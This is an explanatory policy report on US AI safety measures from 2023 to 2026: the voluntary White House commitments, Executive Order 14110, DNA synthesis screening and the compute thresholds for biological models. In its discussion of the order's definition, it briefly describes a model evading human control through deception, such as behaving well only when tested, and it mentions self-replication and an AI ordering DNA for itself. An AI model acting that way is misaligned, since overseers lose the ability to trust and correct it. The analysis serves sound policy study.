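Few details of the negotiations are public. In May, Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House then held a second meeting, on cybersecurity, at the companies' request. Biden met AI researchers in San Francisco in June, and Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders in July. According to the fact sheet, the administration also consulted 20 foreign governments, including those of the UK and Japan, about the commitments.

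An Associated Press report carried by PBS said the administration "brokered" the safeguards. The fact sheets don't identify who proposed the five testing priorities or who put biology first. They mention a meeting on cybersecurity but none on biological weapons.

Some of the ideas in the commitments predated them. Altman had publicly proposed testing whether models could copy themselves, and Anthropic had been studying biological misuse for months. Warner thought the commitments included much of what he had asked for in letters to several AI companies in April, such as stronger internal security and better documentation. The companies may well have suggested parts of the list, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

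### The same list in September and October

Eight more companies joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the text for this group, lists the same five priorities in the same words and order, but adds that companies should address each one "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". A company that makes an image generator could reasonably skip the biological tests on that basis, but each company would decide for itself what was relevant.

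The September text also changed the scope to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best one. Under the July wording, a company well behind OpenAI might never have had to test anything.

On 30 October the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, welcomed the voluntary *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. It lists seven risks for developers to consider when they test their systems. The first five follow the order of the American list.

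| Place in list | White House, July and September | G7 code, October |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Biological, chemical and radiological risks | Adds nuclear risks and mentions non-state actors |
| 2 | Cyber capabilities | Specifies "offensive" cyber capabilities |
| 3 | Tool use and control of physical systems | Adds interference with critical infrastructure |
| 4 | Self-replication | Adds models that train other models |
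| 5 | Societal risks, such as bias | Adds risks to individuals and communities, and breaches of privacy law |
| 6 | No entry | Threats to democratic values and human rights |
| 7 | No entry | A chain reaction that could harm a whole city, community or field of activity |

The item on weapons in the G7 code of conduct repeats the White House's wording about barriers to entry almost exactly. The administration had said in July that it wanted the commitments to support the G7's work, and Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* described the code as building on those commitments. The G7 governments probably started from the American list instead of ranking the dangers themselves, so the code is weak evidence that each had decided biology came first.

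The G7 code goes slightly further on control. A model that trains other models could pass on dangerous traits to systems nobody has tested. The G7 governments also promised to develop ways to monitor whether organisations followed the code, a promise missing from the White House commitments.

### How well the companies kept their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 15 companies that made the commitments in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, then searched for evidence each company had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the scores. The whole team discussed the rest.

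The companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The seven that made their commitments in July averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the September group, perhaps because the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better.

Scores for red-teaming were lower, at 35% on average:

| Red-teaming indicator | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming | 7 |
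| External red-teaming | 8 |
| Coverage of all five priorities | 2 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |

At four of the largest companies, the missing tests were those most closely related to loss of control. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that Amazon or Meta had tested for self-replication or the effects of tool use. Google's testing omitted tool use, and Microsoft's omitted self-replication. Amazon, Google and Meta had all published something on CBRN testing. On this evidence, more of these companies tested for weapons risks than for loss of control, although they had promised to test for both.

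A company that tested privately and published nothing would score zero. This is less unfair for red-teaming than for some other commitments, because the companies had promised to disclose their testing procedures. A low score also doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. The researchers assessed each company's main model at the end of 2024, and some of those models may have been too weak to fall under the July wording. The scoring of coverage also looks uneven. Google lost a point for omitting tool use, but the explanation for Anthropic's point mentions only CBRN, national security and general safety.

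The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, which would help keep a dangerous model away from attackers. The paper gives the average score for this area as both 17% and 23%, apparently because Palantir scores zero in the text and full marks in a table. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government, both through the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that tests models. Such a private channel is particularly useful if a model is found to give dangerous biological help, because the company may have good reason not to publish the details.

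The effect of the promises is harder to judge. Anthropic's work on biological misuse began before July 2023, so its high score isn't evidence that the White House prompted that work. The Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* reports that MIT Technology Review checked on the first seven companies after a year and found that they were doing more red-teaming, but that the effect of the commitments was unclear.

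### Voluntary promises and binding rules

Critics objected that nobody could enforce the commitments. Fist wanted companies to have a way to prove they had met them, because a company may do something on paper without doing it well enough to reduce a risk. Wang and colleagues found that nobody had set up a system to monitor compliance.

Harris (2024), a witness at a Senate hearing that year, argued that voluntary restraint can also fail because of competition. He gave the example of Facebook's owner, which cut back on viral videos in 2018 but later brought them back to win users from TikTok, which had filled the gap. An AI company that delayed a model for biological testing could likewise lose customers to one that didn't. The commitments reduced this risk among the companies that made them, but not the risk from competitors that hadn't.

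The administration largely accepted that voluntary promises weren't enough. They were "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", according to the July text, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues took effect. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) quoted Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, as saying the administration would ask Congress for "regulatory authority to hold the private sector accountable". He said the government had learned from social media that it had to move fast. Congress passed no such law while Biden was president, and the administration used its existing powers in the executive order Biden signed on 30 October.

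## What did Executive Order 14110 require on biological weapons and on loss of control?

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave federal agencies six tasks on AI and weapons of mass destruction, nearly all of them about biology. It gave no agency a task or deadline specifically on loss of control, which it mentions once, in its definition of the AI models that most concerned officials. The test results that companies had to report included results on self-replication, a related danger.

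An executive order is a president's instruction to the federal government. It can tell agencies how to use powers that Congress has given them, but it can't create new ones, and a later president can cancel it. Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, but later continued some of its work on biological weapons.

### The definition of a dual-use foundation model

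The full text is in the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Section 3(k) defines a "dual-use foundation model" as an AI model that meets all of these conditions:

- Its developer trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision, a method in which a model learns from raw data without labels written by people.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.
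- People can apply it in a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

The order gives three examples of the last condition. The first is a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire or use CBRN weapons. The second is a model that enables powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. The third is a model "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

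A model that helped only trained virologists would not fit the weapons example, but officials could still have counted it because the order lists the three dangers only as examples.

The wording on human control does not identify who would be evading that control. The most natural reading is that a model misleads its own developer, perhaps by behaving well only when it is being tested. The wording could also cover a bank trader who uses a model to hide forbidden trades from his supervisors, which would be misuse. On either reading, the example is narrower than loss of control because it leaves out the gradual handover of control, which requires no deception.

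A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards to stop people from using the dangerous capabilities, such as training it to refuse questions about pathogens.

The definition fits specialised biological tools less well. Melissa Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* identified Evo 2, released in February 2025 with 40 billion parameters, as the largest biological model at the time of writing. Smaller models would not meet the size requirement, and a model trained only on genetic sequences might not count as trained on "broad data". The order's reporting rules partly filled this gap by setting a separate, lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

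### Testing, reporting and federal data

The definition imposed no duties by itself. Later sections of the order assigned the work, and they treated the three dangers very differently.

| Part of the order | CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition, 3(k) | Easier access for non-experts | Automated discovery and use of software flaws | Evasion of human control through deception |
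| Testing, 4.1 | Biosecurity benchmarks; tools to assess nuclear, biological and chemical threats | Cybersecurity benchmarks | Not named |
| Company reports, 4.2 | Results of tests on biological weapons | Results of tests on software flaws | Results of tests for self-replication |
| A section of its own | 4.4 | 4.3 | None |
| Federal data, 4.7 | Data that could aid weapon-making | Data that could aid autonomous cyberattacks | Not named |

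Section 4.1 gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming and to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, "such as in the areas of cybersecurity and biosecurity". The Department of Energy also had 270 days to plan tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. It also had to develop safeguards against those threats. The order did not require NIST's guidelines to cover deception, but NIST could have included it because the order's definition of red-teaming covers "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors".

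Section 4.2 contained the order's main requirement for AI companies. Biden gave the Department of Commerce 90 days to require developers of dual-use foundation models to report to the government on their training plans, who held their models' weights, how they protected those weights and the results of red-team tests. Commerce was to do this under the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence.

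Until NIST finished its guidelines, companies had to report the results of any tests of their models relating to biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The list follows the first four testing priorities in July's voluntary commitments, in the same order, but omits societal risks and narrows the weapons item to biology. It doesn't mention deception, so if a model met the definition because it was good at misleading its overseers, the list would not specifically have required its developer to report tests of that ability.

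Section 4.2 required developers to report test results but not to run the tests. A company that had never checked whether its model could copy itself had no result to report. The section also gave the Commerce Department no power to block the release of a model that had done alarmingly well on a biological test.

Section 4.7 dealt with the government's own data. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the US government owns or helps to fund some of the largest collections of DNA sequences and protein structures. Developers can train biological models on them. The Chief Data Officer Council, a group of officials from across government, had 270 days to write guidelines for finding data that could help someone make CBRN weapons. Agencies then had another 180 days to review their holdings and begin to address the most serious risks. If the council took the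 full 270 days, those reviews were due on 22 January 2025, two days after Trump revoked the order.

The order mentions human oversight elsewhere, but in provisions that assume people can overrule the system if they choose to. Section 8 directed a health department task force to consider human oversight of how hospitals and insurers use AI output, and section 7 covered appeals to human reviewers when automated systems decide on public benefits.

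### The six tasks in section 4.4

Section 4.4 of the order covers CBRN threats "with a particular focus on biological weapons". The table lists each task, the agency responsible and the deadline, converted to a date from the number of days given in the order.

| Task | Responsible agency | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate how people could misuse AI to make CBRN threats, and report to the president | Department of Homeland Security | 27 April 2024 |
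| Commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies | Department of Defense | 27 February 2024, for the contract only |
| Write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA | OSTP, the White House science office | 27 April 2024 |
| Begin work with industry on technical standards for screening | Department of Commerce, through NIST | 27 April 2024 |
| Make use of suppliers that follow the framework a condition of research funding | All agencies that fund life sciences research | 180 days after the framework |
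| Develop a way to stress-test screening, then report on the results every year | Department of Homeland Security | 180 days after the framework, for the testing method |

Only the Homeland Security evaluation covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones. The department had to consult AI laboratories, academics and outside testers, identify which types of model might pose CBRN risks, and recommend ways to regulate or oversee their training, release and use.

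The order called for a study, on biology alone, by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government on science. The study was to assess how AI could make biological threats worse and how it could help defend against them. It was also to advise on the national security risks of training models on pathogen data held by the government. The order set no deadline for the study, which the academies published in March 2025.

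### How DNA screening works

The other four tasks in section 4.4 concern companies that make DNA and RNA (nucleic acids). A biologist who needs a particular stretch of DNA can send its sequence to a supplier and receive the molecule by post. Most customers use it for ordinary research, but someone could also order the gene for a toxin, or the parts of a virus that scientists can rebuild from its genetic code.

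To screen an order, the supplier compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is. If the sequence matches a "sequence of concern", the supplier looks into whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. A vaccine laboratory at a known university might get its order after a few questions, but the supplier should refuse and report an order from a private buyer who can't give a credible explanation.

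The length of the sequence checked matters because a short fragment may appear in many harmless organisms and cause false alarms. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, OSTP's 2024 rules required suppliers to compare every stretch of 200 nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA, with the sequences of pathogens and toxins on federal control lists. A stretch was a sequence of concern if its best match was a listed agent, unless an unregulated organism contained exactly the same sequence.

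The idea of screening was much older than the order. CSET explained that the health department had published voluntary guidance in 2010 and updated it in 2023, and that most suppliers already belonged to an industry group whose members promise to screen. The 2023 version recommended checking stretches as short as 50 nucleotides, according to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* from ASPR, the department's preparedness agency. It also covered benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA.

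### Why an order on AI reached DNA suppliers

The order's stated reason is that AI could substantially increase the risk that people misuse synthetic nucleic acids. A chatbot can explain a method and a design tool can propose a sequence, but neither produces a physical virus, so someone who wants to use the design may still have to buy DNA. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes DNA suppliers as one of the few chokepoints between biological knowledge on a computer and the ability to use it.

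Screening has an important advantage over safeguards built into AI models, because it still applies if a customer has removed those safeguards or used a foreign model. The supplier can check an order without knowing which model the customer used. Screening also costs AI developers very little, and it would hinder an AI system that tried to order DNA for itself, as in the scenario Blumenthal had raised in July.

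AI may also make screening less reliable. CSET warned that someone could use a design tool to alter a dangerous sequence until it no longer matched anything on a supplier's list. Screening that looks only for known sequences therefore has to improve as these tools do, which is one reason the order included stress tests.

Biden enforced screening through research funding. Agencies couldn't simply order every supplier to screen, but they could bar grant holders from buying from suppliers that didn't. CSET thought this would cover most biological research, but noted that it would not affect a lone attacker who took no federal money, and that closing this gap would require a law.

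### What Homeland Security and OSTP delivered

The Department of Homeland Security finished its CBRN report on time, in late April 2024, but did not publish it until 21 June. The report was 24 pages long, according to MeriTalk. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quoted the report's central warning that wide access to advanced AI might improve attackers' "ability to conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks".

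The department balanced this with evidence that the tools were still unreliable. Some chemical and biological models had high failure rates, made things up or relied on doubtful data, according to Axios' *DHS* (2024), although officials expected further development to make them more accurate. Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) reported that access to a laboratory also remained an obstacle. The department worried that attackers might get around it by using cloud laboratories, where customers operate the equipment remotely. These findings support a warning about what AI might soon make possible, but they don't measure how much it was already helping attackers.

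FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* reports that the department wanted criteria for keeping sensitive data, such as sequences linked to toxicity, out of public databases that developers could use to train models. It also wanted agreed thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses" from chatbots and a standard framework for outside testing before release. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office that wrote the report, told FedScoop that the companies wanted to do a good job but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job".

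Biden had asked for recommendations on regulating or overseeing models. The department mostly proposed guidance, standards and training, none of it binding. It also said the lack of an overall legal framework for AI research and development was a major difficulty.

OSTP published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on 29 April 2024, two days after the deadline. The framework was a recommendation to suppliers that would become a requirement for federally funded researchers. To follow it, suppliers had to screen orders and customers, keep records, and report suspicious orders to the FBI, according to *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*.

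Suppliers attested to their own compliance. In September 2024 OSTP tightened this requirement slightly, telling suppliers to update the attestation every January and have it signed by someone with authority to answer for the company. It also clarified that suppliers should check every customer's identity but need not verify a customer's legitimacy for sequences known to pose no risk.

The same revision gave researchers a compliance deadline of April 2025, which was about six months later than the original order had allowed and after Biden had left office.

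### What survived the revocation

When Trump revoked the order, he withdrew its instruction to make AI companies report to Commerce, its reference to evasion of human control, and its interim list of tests, including the one for self-replication.

Trump's Executive Order 14292, of 5 May 2025, kept DNA screening, although it was mainly about research that could make pathogens more dangerous. It told OSTP to revise or replace the 2024 screening framework, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Hopkins expected the new version by 1 August 2025. In *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, NTI, a non-profit that works to prevent nuclear and biological disasters, welcomed the plan to strengthen screening but warned that other parts of the order threatened valuable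 research.

In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan with its own section on biosecurity. Hopkins summarised three measures:

- Every institution with federal research funding would have to use suppliers that screen, and the government would enforce this instead of relying on suppliers' word.
- OSTP would bring government and industry together to find a way for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers. A supplier that sees only one fragment of a dangerous sequence may not realise that another company is making the rest.
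- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, would evaluate frontier systems for national security risks, including biological ones, in partnership with their developers.

The enforcement measure goes further than Biden's framework, and the plan's inclusion of screening shows that support for screening did not depend on support for his AI policy. Hopkins had recommended several of these measures and so was not a neutral judge of them. She advised CAISI to focus on risks that could lead to a pandemic, because dozens of tests for lesser dangers would use up its limited money and staff.

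The August deadline passed without a new framework, and the status of the old one became unclear. ChinaTalk wrote that the administration had dropped it. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* said only that agencies would revise or replace it. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) still treated the old framework's 13 October 2026 deadline as in force. From that date, suppliers were due to look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. Ram wrote on 2 October that the government had not yet issued the promised guidance on how to do this.

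In June 2026 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis joined many AI and biosecurity figures in an open letter asking Congress to make nucleic acid synthesis screening compulsory. GEN reproduced the letter in *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. The measure was easy for the AI laboratory leaders to support, since most of the cost would fall on DNA suppliers.

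### The position in late 2026

The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* compares it with the 2024 framework:

| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to use approved suppliers | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | The same group |
| Shortest sequence to screen | 200 nucleotides, until October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
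| Evidence that a supplier complies | The supplier's own attestation | Certification, with screening tools that NIST has verified |
| Benchtop synthesisers | Rules on their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screening tool has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |

A researcher who violates the policy can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. Violations can also count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

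王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, summarised what three researchers told the journal *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he doubted that NIST would have enough money for the work. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worried that an attacker could still split an order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy doesn't cover synthesisers already in use and that people can alter DNA without having it synthesised from scratch. She wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would help in any pandemic, deliberate or not.

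The policy also applies only within the United States. ChinaTalk put China's share of the world's DNA suppliers at about 34%, and warned that customers could send orders to countries with looser rules. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, was more hopeful, arguing that foreign suppliers might adopt screening to keep access to American customers. That incentive would be weaker for suppliers that sell mainly in their own countries.

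The policy also still leaves out private laboratories and individuals in the United States, three years after CSET pointed out the same gap in Biden's order. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Tom Cotton, a Republican, have introduced a bill that would require the government to act on screening, and the House has a narrower one. NTI has urged Congress to combine proposals from both chambers into one law covering every supplier, and to pass it early in the term that begins in January 2027.

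## How did the order's computing threshold for biological models work?

Executive Order 14110 used two computing thresholds to decide which AI models companies had to report to the government. The general threshold was 10^26 operations. For models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", it was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

A biological sequence model learns from strings of DNA, RNA or protein, much as a chatbot learns from text. Some predict the shape of a protein or the effect of a mutation, and others propose new proteins. Scientists use them to develop medicines and enzymes, but CSET warned that people could also use such tools to design new pathogens or toxins.

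### What a developer above the line had to report

The order's two thresholds were temporary, applying only until the secretary of commerce defined the technical conditions for reporting. Section 4.2(b) required the secretary to do this after consulting the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the director of national intelligence, and then to update the conditions regularly. The secretary could therefore change or replace either threshold without going back to the president or Congress.

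A developer above either threshold had the same duties. It had to report its training plans, the security of its model's weights, its red-team results and what it had done to make the model safer.

The testing item suited chatbots better than biological models. The interim list of tests covered software flaws and self-replication, which are unlikely to matter for a model that produces only protein sequences. Its entry on biological weapons concerned "lowering the barrier to entry" for non-state actors, so it did not clearly cover a protein design tool that only a skilled laboratory could use.

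The order also required reports on computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would reach the biological threshold in about 17 minutes and the general threshold in about 12 days. Real clusters run more slowly, but the comparison roughly shows how small a training run the biological threshold could cover.

### How to estimate training compute

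Engineers usually estimate the training compute of a language model with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is the unit of data that a model reads. In a chatbot it is often a short word or part of a word, and in many protein models it is one amino acid, the building block of proteins. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter. The formula counts every parameter for every token, so it overstates the compute for models that use only some of their parameters on each token.

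Training a model with 100 billion parameters on one trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^11 × 10^12, or 6 × 10^23, operations. That is six times the biological threshold and less than one hundredth of the general one. The developer would therefore have to report if the tokens were protein sequences, but not if they were English text.

An outsider who doesn't know how many tokens a developer used can instead multiply the number of chips by their speed and the length of the training run, then allow for the time the chips spend idle. The two methods can give noticeably different answers, which matters for a model close to the threshold.

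### Which biological models were above the line

The example above matches a real protein model, xTrimoPGLM-100B. *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, a January 2024 analysis by the research group Epoch AI, put its training compute at about 6 × 10^23 operations. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap trained the model between January and June 2023. It was roughly the size of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released three years earlier.

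The next large step came in 2024 with ESM3, a model that works with the sequence, structure and function of proteins. The developers' announcement, Biohub's *ESM3*, gives its training compute as more than 10^24 operations, which they believed was the most anyone had used for a biological model. According to NVIDIA's *EvolutionaryScale Debuts With ESM3 Generative AI Model for Protein Design*, this was roughly 25 times the compute of its predecessor, ESM-2. That would put ESM-2 at about 4 × 10^22 operations, below the order's threshold.

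| Model | Year | Parameters | Training compute | Position against 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 (a large version) | 2022 | 15 billion | About 4 × 10^22 | Below |
| Galactica | 2022 | 120 billion | More than 10^23 | Above, but trained mostly on text |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 2023 | 100 billion | About 6 × 10^23 | Six times the line |
| ESM3 (largest version) | 2024 | 98 billion | More than 10^24 | More than ten times the line |
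| Evo 2 | 2025 | 40 billion | Depends on the number of tokens | Above if trained on more than about 420 billion tokens |

The entry for Evo 2, a DNA model, comes from the formula. Evo 2 would have crossed the threshold with less than half as many training tokens as xTrimoPGLM used, so it was very probably above it. Trump had revoked the order by the time the developers released Evo 2.

In January 2024, Epoch AI counted more than a dozen biological models within a factor of ten of the threshold. It estimated that compute for such models had grown by a factor of 8 to 10 each year, so the successor to a model just under 10^22 might have crossed the threshold in little more than a year. A later Epoch AI analysis of more models found slower growth. Compute for the leading protein language models had risen by a factor of about 3.7 each year since 2021, and for specialised protein models by about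 2.2. At those rates, the number of reports would have grown slowly, and no biological model would have come near 10^26 for years.

### Where the figure of 10^23 came from

Section 4.2 gives no reason for either threshold, and officials do not appear to have published one elsewhere. The Commerce Department's proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) repeated both thresholds without explaining them.

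Officials may have picked round numbers a little above the computing used to train models already in use, so that companies would mostly report new ones. The department wrote in 2024 that the general threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Most of the leading biological models were also below the biological threshold when Biden signed the order.

Another explanation is that officials thought a specialised model could become dangerous with less compute than a general one, because all of its training is on biology. This would explain why the biological threshold was lower, but not why it was a thousand times lower rather than a hundred or ten thousand. Both explanations may be right, but there is no direct evidence for either.

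The biological threshold may have applied to nobody in its first months. In January 2024, Epoch AI named one biological sequence model above the threshold, and it came from China. The order probably didn't cover the model's developers, since the later proposed rule covered American citizens, permanent residents and organisations, and anyone located in the United States.

CSET interpreted the lower threshold for biological models to mean that they would have more oversight than general models. This was true for two models trained with the same amount of compute, but a leading chatbot was far more likely than a protein model to cross its own threshold in the next few years.

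### Whether more compute means more danger

There is some evidence that biological models improve with scale. Biohub describes how ESM3's developers tested versions with 1.4 billion to 98 billion parameters on designing proteins with certain atoms in specified positions, and the larger versions succeeded more often. The developers had an interest in showing that their largest model was worth its cost, and they tested protein design rather than help with a weapon. Still, the results suggest that compute is relevant to what a biological model can do.

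Later work casts doubt on the threshold's relevance. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a 2026 survey of 1,196 models, concluded that progress depended more on the quality and availability of data than on compute. It added that compute might be even less relevant to capabilities that people could misuse. This judgement is notable because Epoch AI has no obvious reason to play down compute, which it often treats as the central measure in its work on frontier models.

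Compute is also a poor guide to what a model is for. Epoch AI found that the top protein language models used about ten times the compute of the top specialised models, such as AlphaFold. The threshold was therefore more likely to cover a broad model than a tool built for one job, even if the tool was better at that job. Halstead argued in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that biological tools may pose greater risks than chatbots and will probably need their own policy response. The order did set a separate threshold for them, but most would never reach it.

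The 2026 survey found models that used from 10^17 to 10^24 operations, where developers had published enough to tell. Most had between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. One category of models predicts the properties of pathogens, such as how easily a virus spreads or whether it resists drugs. Some of these models learn from GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. A small model of this kind might deserve more attention than a huge one that designs industrial enzymes, yet only the huge model's developer would have to report it.

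Many tools that design small molecules were exempt from the biological threshold for a different reason. They learn from databases of chemicals, not biological sequences, so the general threshold of 10^26 applied to them. Withers had mentioned one of these tools, which researchers had turned towards chemical weapons, when discussing the voluntary commitments.

### Models adapted from other models

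Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. It needs much less compute than training a model from scratch, because the original developer has already done most of the training. About a fifth of the models in the 2026 survey were fine-tuned, and 58 of them were based on some version of ESM-2.

According to Biohub's announcement, BioNTech and InstaDeep fine-tuned an ESM model on the spike protein of the COVID-19 virus to detect worrying variants, and it flagged 16 of them before the World Health Organization designated them. The companies were trying to protect public health, but a model that can recognise a more dangerous variant has learned something about what makes a virus dangerous, and training it to do so probably took only a tiny fraction of 10^23 operations.

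The order didn't specify whether a developer who adapted an existing model should count the compute used to train the original. If that compute counted, anyone who made a small change to ESM3 would have had to report. If it didn't, a developer could have made a model above the threshold much more dangerous without reporting anything. The question made no practical difference for ESM-2, because neither the original nor a typical adaptation would have crossed the threshold.

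Fine-tuning can also undo safety measures. The developers of Evo 2 and the openly released version of ESM3 left certain viral sequences out of the training data. Epoch AI noted that anyone with such a model's weights could restore the missing ability by training it on the right data.

### What counted as "primarily" biological

The lower threshold applied only to models trained primarily on biological data. Galactica's training, for example, used more than 10^23 operations and included large databases of proteins and genes, but most of the data was text. Epoch AI thought the model probably did not fall under the biological threshold.

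A much larger model could avoid it in the same way. Epoch AI estimated that all known protein sequences came to about 1.4 trillion tokens, while a model trained with 10^25 operations would typically learn from about 10 trillion. A developer could therefore include every known protein, and biology would make up only 14% of the data. The developer would not have to report the model, even though the protein part of the training alone would use about 1.4 × 10^24 operations by the formula above, 14 times the biological threshold.

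*Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, by the youth AI campaign group Encode Justice, made the point with two imagined models. In the first, 60% of the training data is biological. In the second, only 40% is, but there is twice as much data overall, so the model is trained on a third more biological data and still escapes the lower threshold. The group suggested either a fixed percentage or a limit on the total amount of biological data. It admitted that a percentage would still miss some large mixed models, and that a fixed amount could become outdated as model designs changed.

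The word "sequence" raised a similar problem. ESM3's developers trained it on protein structures and functions as well as sequences, including hundreds of millions of predicted examples. Most people would call it a biological model, but whether sequences made up most of its data depends on how one counts the data.

### The conflict with the order's own definition

The order aimed its reporting duty at companies working on potential dual-use foundation models, which it defined as having broad training data and at least tens of billions of parameters. The threshold for biological models applied to "any model" above 10^23 operations, which smaller models can exceed. For example, training a model with 5 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^23 operations.

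The developer of that model had to report if exceeding the threshold was enough, but not if the model also had to meet the definition of a dual-use foundation model, because it was too small. Epoch AI read the order the first way, but Commerce later wrote that it intended the requirements to apply to dual-use foundation models that met the technical conditions. On the second reading, even a very large protein model might have been exempt if its data did not count as broad.

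The order also referred to "companies", but according to the 2026 survey, universities produce most of the publicly documented AI models in biology. Commerce's proposed rule addressed this by defining "company" to include academic institutions and research centres.

### The case for a provisional line

The threshold triggered only a duty to report, so including a harmless model meant only some extra paperwork. Commerce estimated that its proposed rule would take all new respondents together about 5,000 hours a year. Officials would learn from the reports who was training the largest models and what their tests had found, and could use this information to choose a better threshold.

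Encode Justice defended the use of compute, which it thought was probably the best proxy available. It conceded that a narrow biological model far below its threshold could be as dangerous as a general model above its own. It wanted officials to revise the thresholds twice a year.

Critics of the Commerce proposal preferred to measure a model's performance. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024), from ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, called compute "a poor measure of AI model risk", because some large models pose little threat and some smaller ones perform better. This criticism is persuasive for biology, but the alternative was hard to apply in 2023. Developers can measure a model's performance only after training it, and they need agreed tests to do so. NIST had only just received instructions to start work on benchmarks for biosecurity.

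A simple threshold was therefore a reasonable place to start. Its main weakness was that it drew attention to the developers who least needed scrutiny. Villalobos and Atanasov found in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* that fewer than 3% of more than 360 biological models had safeguards, though the most capable ones tended to have more. Officials would have heard from the makers of ESM3, who had published a framework for responsible development, but not from the makers of hundreds of smaller models with no safeguards.

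### What the Commerce Department did with the threshold

On 26 January 2024 the department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, dual-use foundation models. On 11 September it published its proposal for regular reporting. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), the part of the department responsible, said it wanted details of developers' activities, their cybersecurity and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, including the ability to help non-experts with CBRN weapons.

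Under the proposed rule, a company that planned a training run of more than 10^26 operations within six months would notify the bureau. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters at the time.

The text of Commerce's proposed rule left out the biological threshold. In the introduction, Commerce wrote that it would cover models above 10^23 "in a separate survey", so it had not formally abandoned the threshold. But under the proposed text, a developer of biological models would have had no duty to report until its model reached the general threshold. There is no public sign that Commerce ever sent the survey, and it had not made the wider rule final when Trump revoked the order.

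The rule also included fine-tuning in its definition of training. But it applied the threshold to a "training run" and did not specify whether a developer fine-tuning an existing model should also count the computing used to train the original.

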